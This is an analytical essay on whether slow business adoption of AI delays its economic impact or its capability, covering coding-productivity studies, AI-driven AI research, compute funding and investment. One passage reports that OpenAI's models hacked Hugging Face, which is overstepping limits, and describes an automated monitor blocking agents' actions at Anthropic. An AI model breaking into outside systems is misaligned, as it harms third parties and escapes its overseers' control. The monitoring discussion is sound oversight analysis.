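In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls slow diffusion an excuse for what models can't do. He notes that firms hire people all the time. Quoting the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled, enterprising immigrants join a new economy immediately, and that equally capable AI could do the same.

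Patel thinks such an AI would be even easier to hire than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Employers often can't tell good applicants from bad ones, but a firm could run another copy of an AI that had already done the job well. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would spend trillions on AI that could replace them. Since AI developers earn far less, he concludes that their models are nowhere near as capable as these workers.

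Patel thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist whose work includes judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that people are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for every small task in every laboratory.

Test results can overstate how useful a tool is. *Lab vs. Life* describes a system for predicting sepsis that its maker, the software company Epic, found highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, the system missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed staff with false alarms.

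The best reply to Patel is that his comparison applies only to AI that can do a whole job. If a model can do 70% of a claims handler's tasks, the insurer has to decide who does the rest, how work passes between that person and the model, and who is responsible for mistakes. A model that could do everything would require much less reorganisation. So Patel gives a good reason to think that AI can't yet replace a typical office worker, but a weaker reason to think that firms already use current models as much as they usefully could.

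The comparison with immigrants also leaves out that firms are already set up to employ people. They have contracts, payrolls and managers for them, and the law holds people responsible for what they do. Even so, a doctor or lawyer who moves abroad often needs a new licence before practising. This objection is strongest for regulated professions and much weaker for jobs such as data entry or marketing.

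Revenue is also a poor measure of capability. A developer that charges two cents for a letter earns two cents, even if the letter would have taken $15 of staff time to write. Competition can keep prices low however useful the models are. Patel also exaggerates the gap when he puts it at four orders of magnitude. Dividing $30 trillion by 10,000 gives $3 billion, which is less than the leading developers were already earning.

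Patel expects AI that can fully automate nearly all knowledge work within a decade or two, and says learning on the job at a human level may take another five to ten years. He expects AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. If he is right about why use is low, a long diffusion lag today doesn't imply a long one after AI learns to work like an employee.

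### Two studies of software work

Software is a good place to look for missing capability because friction there is relatively low. The work is already digital, programmers can often test a change within minutes, and most products don't need a regulator's approval. Patel excludes coding from his claim that AI provides little value.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where friction was especially low. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, and in June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version.

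He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose to 2.31 times the baseline.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removed trends that affected everyone by comparing them with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their more cautious estimate was 1.46 times the original output. One stricter method gave an average effect of only about 14%. The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

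*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studthe activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the estimates for all the tools combined.

| Stage | Increase after adoption |
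|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,600% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions) | 30% |

The 30% consists of 10 points from tools that complete code as a programmer types and 20 points from agents that work alongside the programmer. It excludes agents that work on their own, because they can't release software. The release estimate also varied by tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own agent showed almost no increase. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may attract more skilled programmers.

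Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work later on. We can simplify their model to one stage, with equal weights for code *X* and human work *H*:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. All quantities start at 1.

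| Code | Human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

Increasing code to 2.8 times its original level, matching the measured increase in commits, raises output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if people also completed twice as much of the later work, output would more than double.

### What a bottleneck after coding implies

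At the company He et al. studied, code review became the bottleneck. Pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by half. The company kept up largely by using automated reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Written comments from human reviewers also became rarer.

If friction caused the bottleneck, people were reviewing code partly because the company's procedures dated from before AI. The company and other firms could then safely give some of that review to existing models. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which fits this view.

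If missing capability is the cause, human reviewers were catching mistakes that AI reviewers miss. Removing the human reviewers would speed up merging but leave more faults in the software. The researchers warn that their measures don't capture most defects or how hard the code will be to maintain, so the damage might not show up for years.

If friction is holding releases back, they should catch up with coding as firms redesign their work, even if models stop improving. If the cause is missing capability, releases will catch up only when AI can judge whether a change is correct and worth making. Until then, a high coding score would overstate AI's contribution to the finished product, even if it measured coding accurately.

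Demirer thinks both friction and missing capability keep AI unused. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports his view that current workflows belong to an earlier era and that people have to do some technical tasks because AI isn't good at them. Ramp's finding that token use follows the working week fits either cause, since people may supervise AI out of habit or because they need to.

Customer demand can also be the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use of new apps in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. If people don't want more apps, even a perfect AI programmer wouldn't increase total use.

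### Four predictions and the evidence

| Situation | If friction is the main cause | If missing capability is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A better model arrives, but firms don't reorganise | Use barely changes | Use rises quickly |
| New firms have no old routines | They use AI much more than older firms | They use it about as little |
| Regulation is light | Use is much heavier than under strict rules | Use is about the same |
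| Firms or workers try AI | Most keep it once it is set up | Many abandon it because the results disappoint |

The best evidence on new models comes from developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Demirer and colleagues found that its effect on their commits levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November. Early users of GitHub's 2022 autocomplete tool, whose underlying model didn't change, showed no such rise. They conclude that the effect of agents grew more because models improved than because developers gained practice, but they had only about four weeks of data after the November release.

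He and colleagues found that developers' gains grew as they used AI more, which could mean that practice matters, but they couldn't separate practice from better models. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so simple comparisons over time can mislead. Melas-Kyriazi of Cursor, which sells a coding tool, makes such a comparison. He reports that weekly AI messages per user rose 44% at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the releases of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The study by Demirer and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because it has a comparison group. The developer Simon Willison (2026) also felt that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had made much harder coding problems solvable. Missing capability therefore probably did limit AI use among programmers who already had the tools.

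It is less clear whether better models also bring in new firms. When paid adoption among Ramp's customers stalled at 45% in November 2025, the company's *Business AI adoption flatlines* said that growth could restart if models improved or if firms learned how to use existing ones. Adoption later grew again, but both changes could have happened at once.

No single comparison isolates new firms. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning showing that startups built around AI have fewer layers of management than similar firms. That fits the friction explanation, but because the sample was chosen for its use of AI, it can't show how common such use is among new firms. ChatGPT Enterprise's early adopters were mostly large companies that had invested more in research and organisation, which suggests that a lack of old routines doesn't make up for a lack of money and skilled staff.

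The age of a firm's code may also matter. In the study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories (project folders) created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Procurement and company policy can't easily explain this difference, because both kinds of code belonged to the same company. Models may handle modern programming languages better, or the older code may depend on knowledge nobody wrote down.

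The evidence on regulation is weakest. In the BTOS, finance and insurance firms use AI far more than retailers do, although finance is more heavily regulated, so strict rules clearly don't prevent all use. But finance also involves much more desk work, and a bank that uses AI to write advertisements counts as an adopter even if regulation keeps AI out of its lending decisions. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that firms in lightly regulated countries will adopt AI faster and outcompete others. National adoption rates can't test this because they don't compare the same task under different rules.

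Few programmers seem to abandon AI after trying it. The gains that Demirer and colleagues measured lasted at least 30 weeks, whereas the burst of activity after developers bought a GitHub subscription without AI features faded in about five weeks. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had trouble repeating its experiment on how AI affects programmers' speed because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Lower pay also put some off. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than before.

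There is less evidence about abandonment outside software. Token use among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers grew fourfold, so heavier use by some more than made up for any customers who left, but the growth figure doesn't show how many left. Disappointment might also explain why executives in most of the countries Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect fewer firms to use generative AI.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 81% had tried chatbots for research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Many may never have tried an agent, so the gap doesn't measure how many gave them up. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents. Everyone could buy the same agents, so differences in training, money or colleagues' habits probably explain part of the higher use at top universities, unless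 researchers there do work that suits agents better.

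## Whether slow diffusion only delays the impact

If friction explains most of the slow uptake, a forecaster can argue that it postpones AI's effects but not the AI itself. This delay-only argument has three premises:

1. AI capability depends on developers' research, computing power and staff.
2. Those inputs depend little on how many other firms use AI.
3. Sufficiently capable AI would lower the cost of its own adoption.

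The first two premises imply that slow diffusion does not affect the capability timeline. The third implies that large economic effects could follow the capability sooner than they followed electricity.

A forecaster might expect AI that can do any office job in 2031 and a surge in productivity in 2050. Suppose surveys in 2029 show less adoption than she expected. If slow diffusion only delays the impact, she can push back her date for the surge and keep her date for the AI. But if developers needed their customers' money to pay for research, both dates would depend on adoption, and she couldn't change only one.

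### AI use inside AI companies

National adoption rates contain almost no information about AI developers, the companies that matter most for the capability timeline. The BTOS counts each developer as one firm, no matter how much of its research AI does. But if AI helps a developer's staff build a better model, all of the developer's customers can benefit.

AI developers also face less friction in adopting AI than other firms do. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) points out that they are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI and free to use their newest models immediately.

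Anthropic has published a measure of how much of its own research and development its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), devised by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
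|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person | None |
| AL4 ("leads") | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Does large parts of a task under close direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than that, or nothing | Less than 10% |

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

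So Claude rated its own contribution, using records that Anthropic chose and outsiders can't see. The records may omit work that leaves few written traces, such as deciding in conversation which idea to pursue. The sharp rise could also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just below the AL4 level in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them all above it within a few months.

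The 26% figure doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic's research has become either. If Claude's share of the work took no staff time, and people did the rest at their old pace, output would rise by at most 35%. In practice, people still have to supervise Claude, but they may also do the rest of their work faster with its help.

Better evidence is hard to find. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in a test based on published papers, and 15 months later they had practically mastered the test. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and proposes other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown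 University, says that for now almost all the evidence comes from patchy information that companies choose to release.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Those evaluators could help by checking a sample of the ratings by hand.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

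Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. In their model, progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

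return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both triple each year, so they set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate the third number at 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and ECI scores.

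Nobody has measured well how much each additional ECI point raises research productivity, so they calculate how large the gain would have to be for acceleration to become self-sustaining. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI raised productivity. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087), so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

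At 9%, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, with the total approaching 2.3%. AI can therefore more than double the effect of each improvement and shorten the capability timeline without setting off an explosion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for a similar omission. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

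The conclusion that the loop falls short is sensitive to the inputs.

| Change in the estimates | Threshold per ECI point | Actual gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| AI makes researchers twice as productive instead of four times | 15% | 4% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold yearly progress, which would mean the loop is already self-sustaining. But they think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and METR has found that people struggle to estimate such gains accurately. The gain per point is probably growing as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

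Even if AI takes over part of the research, the rest can limit progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing power needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. No improvement to that process alone can more than double overall efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the wider economy needs. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making a program run faster. An AI developer could then speed up its research dramatically while its models remained mediocre at settling insurance claims. Insurers would then be slow to adopt AI because the models weren't good enough at the work.

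Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical that extra research will produce faster progress. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, which led the field to neglect neural networks for decades. It cites a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If AI mostly produces more research of the existing kind, faster work could leave new ideas just as neglected. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a risk but sees no sign of it in the measures of AI progress so far.

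### The case for AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if capability advances quickly, so they mainly dispute the third premise of the delay-only argument. They think better AI will do little to remove the obstacles to its use.

Safety is a large part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will diffuse slowly in high-stakes uses. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that informs decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to test because nobody can anticipate every situation in which they might fail. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, often enforce this caution. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow diffusion to remain the norm wherever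 mistakes have serious consequences.

AI also needs experience that it can't always gather quickly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars must gain much of their experience on real roads, where safety limits how fast developers can expand their trials. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on drug trials and on experiments with economic policy.

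Institutions can be slower still. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, without relieving the bottleneck. In legal services, productivity gains can lead to an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage, and the court has more to read.

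### The reply that careless adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group argues in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that they looked at the most cautious institutions, when the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. For example, doctors can start using ChatGPT immediately, even if their hospital takes years to approve a system for predicting sepsis.

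The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. As an example of carelessness, it describes a 2025 update by the social network X that made its chatbot call itself "MechaHitler". The company withdrew the chatbot only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

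These examples are good evidence that many people will use AI without waiting for permission or proof that it is safe, but weaker evidence about how soon organisations will let AI make important decisions. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still chooses the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor's 50 systems were used to make decisions, so both sides can be right about the cases they describe. The adoption figures are also uncertain, since the American Medical Association's survey found far fewer doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

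A related objection is that most people use AI for very little of their working time. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since someone drafting a national tariff policy could get the crucial formula from a chatbot in a single session. That is a reasonable point about political influence, but large productivity gains require AI to do a great deal of work, not just give occasional advice.

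Firms that adopt AI aggressively could still change a whole industry by taking customers from cautious competitors. Suppose an insurer with 2% of the market has AI handle its claims and cuts its prices. If its odds of winning each customer then rise by 50% a year, it will have half the market after about ten years, even if no rival adopts AI. Competition can therefore overcome reluctance, but it takes time, and a law requiring a person to approve every claim would hold back this insurer too.

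The AI Futures Project's scenario requires only AI developers, governments and the military to adopt AI quickly. The project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and US defence contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers. If those groups matter most, national adoption rates mostly cover less relevant organisations.

### How much of the delay AI could remove

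The two sides disagree most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with little or no human help. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected this to begin within two to ten years. It also expected that the resulting AI could help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that they had barely discussed recursive self-improvement because, in their view, a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan's view that slow diffusion would apply even to recursive self-improvement.

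A simple formula shows what is at stake for the forecaster who expects a lag of 19 years after 2031. Let *f* be the share of the lag that AI can't shorten, such as elections, clinical trials and the time people need to build trust. If AI makes the rest go *s* times as fast, then:

lag = 19 × (f + (1 − f) / s)

The table assumes that AI makes everything it can speed up go ten times as fast.

| Share of the lag AI can't shorten | Remaining lag | Year of impact |
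|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17.3 years | 2048 |
| 50% | 10.5 years | 2041 |
| 10% | 3.6 years | 2034 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is close to the first row, and the AI Futures Project's is close to the last. In the first row, more capable AI would barely shorten the lag, which can't fall below 17.1 years. For forecasting, the remaining obstacles therefore matter more than how intelligent the AI is. Current adoption statistics can't show which obstacles will remain, because today's systems can't yet do most of the work of reorganising a company.

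Both sides qualify their positions. The AI Futures Project agrees that some institutions will resist AI for as long as they can and that factories will face more barriers than offices. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also describe their thesis as partly prescriptive. They think many limits on AI should lie outside the systems themselves, so they want society to choose part of the delay they predict.

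*AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that gradual early effects don't prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. We would expect a slow start if AI never speeds up its own adoption, but also if it does so only after becoming more capable.

### If most of the value comes from broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work across the economy rather than from automating research. If they are right, wide use is part of the transformation, whereas the delay-only argument places it after the important work in the laboratory.

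As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose an economy grows by 2% a year and research accounts for half of that growth. If AI doubles the contribution of research, growth rises to 3%, and after 20 years output is about 22% higher than it would have been without AI. If AI instead lets people in ordinary jobs produce twice as much, output is 100% higher once firms everywhere use it. Faster research would take about 71 years to produce the same gain.

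The result depends on how much AI speeds up research. If research contributed ten times as much as before, growth would be 11% a year, and after about eight years output would be twice what it would otherwise have been. But discoveries raise output only when people use them. A new battery material doesn't raise productivity until someone builds a factory to make it, and a new drug has to pass its trials first. A transformation driven by research would therefore still require a good deal of diffusion, though more of new products than of AI itself.

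So whether slow diffusion "only" delays the impact depends on what a forecaster means by transformative AI.

| What the forecaster is predicting | Whose use of AI it requires | Effect of slow diffusion elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A "country of geniuses in a data center" | Nobody's, once a developer has built it | None, if developers can still pay for research |
| AI that does all of a developer's research | The developer's own | None, on the same condition |
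| AI that could take over the world and is already doubling the rate of scientific progress, as in Toby Ord's forecast | Scientists and engineers in many fields | Delays the scientific part |
| Productivity growth at three to five times its historical rate | Firms across much of the economy | Delays it directly |

A forecaster who uses the capability definitions in the first two rows can accept every adoption survey and still expect transformative AI by 2031. Under the productivity definition, however, slow diffusion delays transformative AI itself. Calling a gap of several decades "only a delay" can also mislead, because laws, competitors and the technology itself could change the impact in that time.

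### Risks that need no wide adoption

Mass unemployment caused by AI would require employers to use it widely, so slow diffusion gives workers and governments more time to prepare. Several other risks depend mainly on what a few organisations can do.

An AI system can cause harm before anyone outside the company that built it adopts it. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was running those models itself, so slow adoption among its customers offered no protection. At Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, on its most-used internal platform alone. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system reviewed their work afterwards and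 passed about 50 cases a week to people. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless, but this is a lot of AI activity for a single developer to oversee.

Rapid progress inside a few companies could also shift power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI research accelerates, a small technical lead could grow until one company or government has far better AI than anyone else. They add that a sudden jump in capability would leave less time to build safeguards against AI with the wrong goals. Neither danger would show up in a survey of how many firms use chatbots.

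Misuse needs few users too, since one criminal group with a capable model can attack thousands of firms that have never used AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse is separate from their argument about jobs, which rests on slow diffusion. To limit misuse, they rely on resilience, which means spreading defences throughout society instead of trying to prevent anyone from getting dangerous AI.

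Slow diffusion can make that kind of defence harder. Attackers might start using a new model within days, while hospitals and water companies take years to approve AI tools that find and fix weaknesses in their software. The same delays that protect jobs would then leave those organisations exposed for longer.

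## Whether weak adoption slows AI development itself

The delay-only argument holds only if AI developers' progress depends little on how much other firms use their products. But adoption could affect capability in three ways. Customers' spending helps pay for computing power (the funding route), their work can supply training data (the data route), and developers learn from their complaints which failures matter in practice (the feedback route).

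### From customers' bills to computing power

Anthropic now depends on its customers to pay for computing much more than it did in 2025. In the first half of that year, its computing costs were twice its revenue, and investors had to cover the difference. A year later, computing costs were 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The costs had nearly quadrupled to $8.95 billion, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that revenue had grown 14-fold to $16.3 billion.

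Its future bills are far larger. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express. That averages about $81 billion a year, although some agreements are conditional. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic therefore needs more revenue or more money from investors. It had $131 billion on hand, enough to cover the average annual commitment for about a year and a half.

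Customers can cut their spending quickly. Ramp Economics Lab has heard from businesses that their contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic rarely commit them to unusually high spending. Data centre construction responds much more slowly. JPMorgan expects most of the money that companies raise for AI in 2027 to pay for construction in 2028, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期*, 2026). After that, developers have to train and release their models, so a fall in demand in 2027 would probably have little effect on new models before 2029, unless a developer ran so short of cash that it cut its research at once.

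Investors can commit money in steps, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that they will, using the returns from each round of products to decide how much to put into the next. Weak adoption could therefore slow the growth of computing power without causing a crash.

### A toy example

Suppose a capability needs 100 times the computing power used to train today's best models. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is:

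years = ln 100 / ln g

The table assumes that weak demand halves *g* from 5 to 2.5, and compares this with a three-year diffusion lag.

| | Growth in training compute | Capability arrives after | Impact arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand, no diffusion lag | 5 times a year | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Strong demand, three-year lag | 5 times a year | 2.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Weak demand, no diffusion lag | 2.5 times a year | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
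| Weak demand, three-year lag | 2.5 times a year | 5.0 years | 8.0 years |

The diffusion lag delays the impact by three years and the capability not at all. Weak demand delays both by about two years.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while if developers use a larger share of their chips for each model or train each model for longer.

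Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute so far. Epoch AI argues in *Longest training run* that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Compute growth may therefore slow even if demand is strong, so a slowdown wouldn't necessarily be a sign of weak adoption.

The toy example also exaggerates the near-term delay, because it cuts growth immediately. Suppose instead that projects already under way keep compute growing fivefold a year for two more years. Compute then grows 25-fold before weak demand has any effect, and the remaining fourfold increase takes 1.5 years. The capability arrives after 3.5 years, about eight months late. A capability that needs 10,000 times today's compute would arrive after 8.5 years instead of 5.7, almost three years late. Weak demand in the next year or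 two therefore matters much more for long timelines than for short ones.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker find the same pattern in a model based on real data (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025). They forecast AI's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. They used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 in their model, instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

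A slowdown caused by weak adoption would have the same effect in this model, although OpenAI's projection wasn't a forecast of weak adoption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the model is limited. They tested the link between compute and time horizon on only two language model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They also assume that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments and not on researchers, human or AI. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%.

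Other researchers expect a smaller effect. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that developers will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues there is a good chance that AI research could speed itself up without more hardware. If so, a shortage of money would delay capability mainly by delaying the point at which AI research starts to do this. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has not reached that point.

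### Has spending run ahead of use?

In November 2025 JPMorgan estimated that the AI industry would need about $650 billion in revenue a year indefinitely to earn a 10% return on the investments the bank expected through 2030. Tom's Hardware's *$650 billion in annual revenue required to deliver 10% return* notes that this equals $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. The bank most feared a repeat of the fibre-optic boom, when telecom companies' revenue grew too slowly to justify further investment.

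JPMorgan's private bank has since published a much larger estimate, that customers would have to spend about $2.9 trillion a year on AI by the early 2030s, according to Lebanon24's *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي تحتاج 3 تريليونات دولار سنوياً*. The bank expects advanced data centres to total 129 gigawatts by 2029. Each gigawatt needs about $11 billion a year in revenue, or roughly $1.5 trillion for computing alone. The total is about twice that because companies that sell models and applications need a margin on top. The two estimates measure different things, so the fourfold increase doesn't mean the outlook worsened that much in a year.

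Leading model providers currently earn a little over $100 billion a year. Growing from that to $3 trillion in five years would mean doubling almost every year, although some of the $3 trillion would go to other companies.

Meanwhile, investment keeps rising. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and their total for the year may reach $740 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times, adds that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta now spend more than they take in. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) was minus $45.2 billion, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier.

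Alphabet expects to invest more than $300 billion in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. 中财网 reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts total AI investment of $1.2 trillion in 2027, while JPMorgan forecasts $1.4 trillion and expects spending to level off from 2028.

These figures show that the industry needs much more revenue, but not that it has overbuilt. A data centre that opens in 2028 has to earn its return from customers from then on, so it makes sense for investors to fund expected demand. But expectations can fall while use is still growing. The four big companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, even though Amazon's cloud revenue had grown by 39%. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom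 to the test*.

So far, economists at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley expect AI investment to grow slightly more slowly in 2027, but not to collapse, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). Lower spending can also result from supply problems rather than weak demand. Microsoft invested less than it had planned in the third quarter because suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

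A few heavy users can also pay for a lot of development. About 250 customers each spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic, or at least $2.5 billion in total. By September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so funding can grow rapidly while the share of firms using AI barely changes. Heavy users may be able to fund the next few models, but the plans for the 2030s depend on much broader use. JPMorgan's private bank assumes that about 63% of the world's knowledge workers will use paid AI services.

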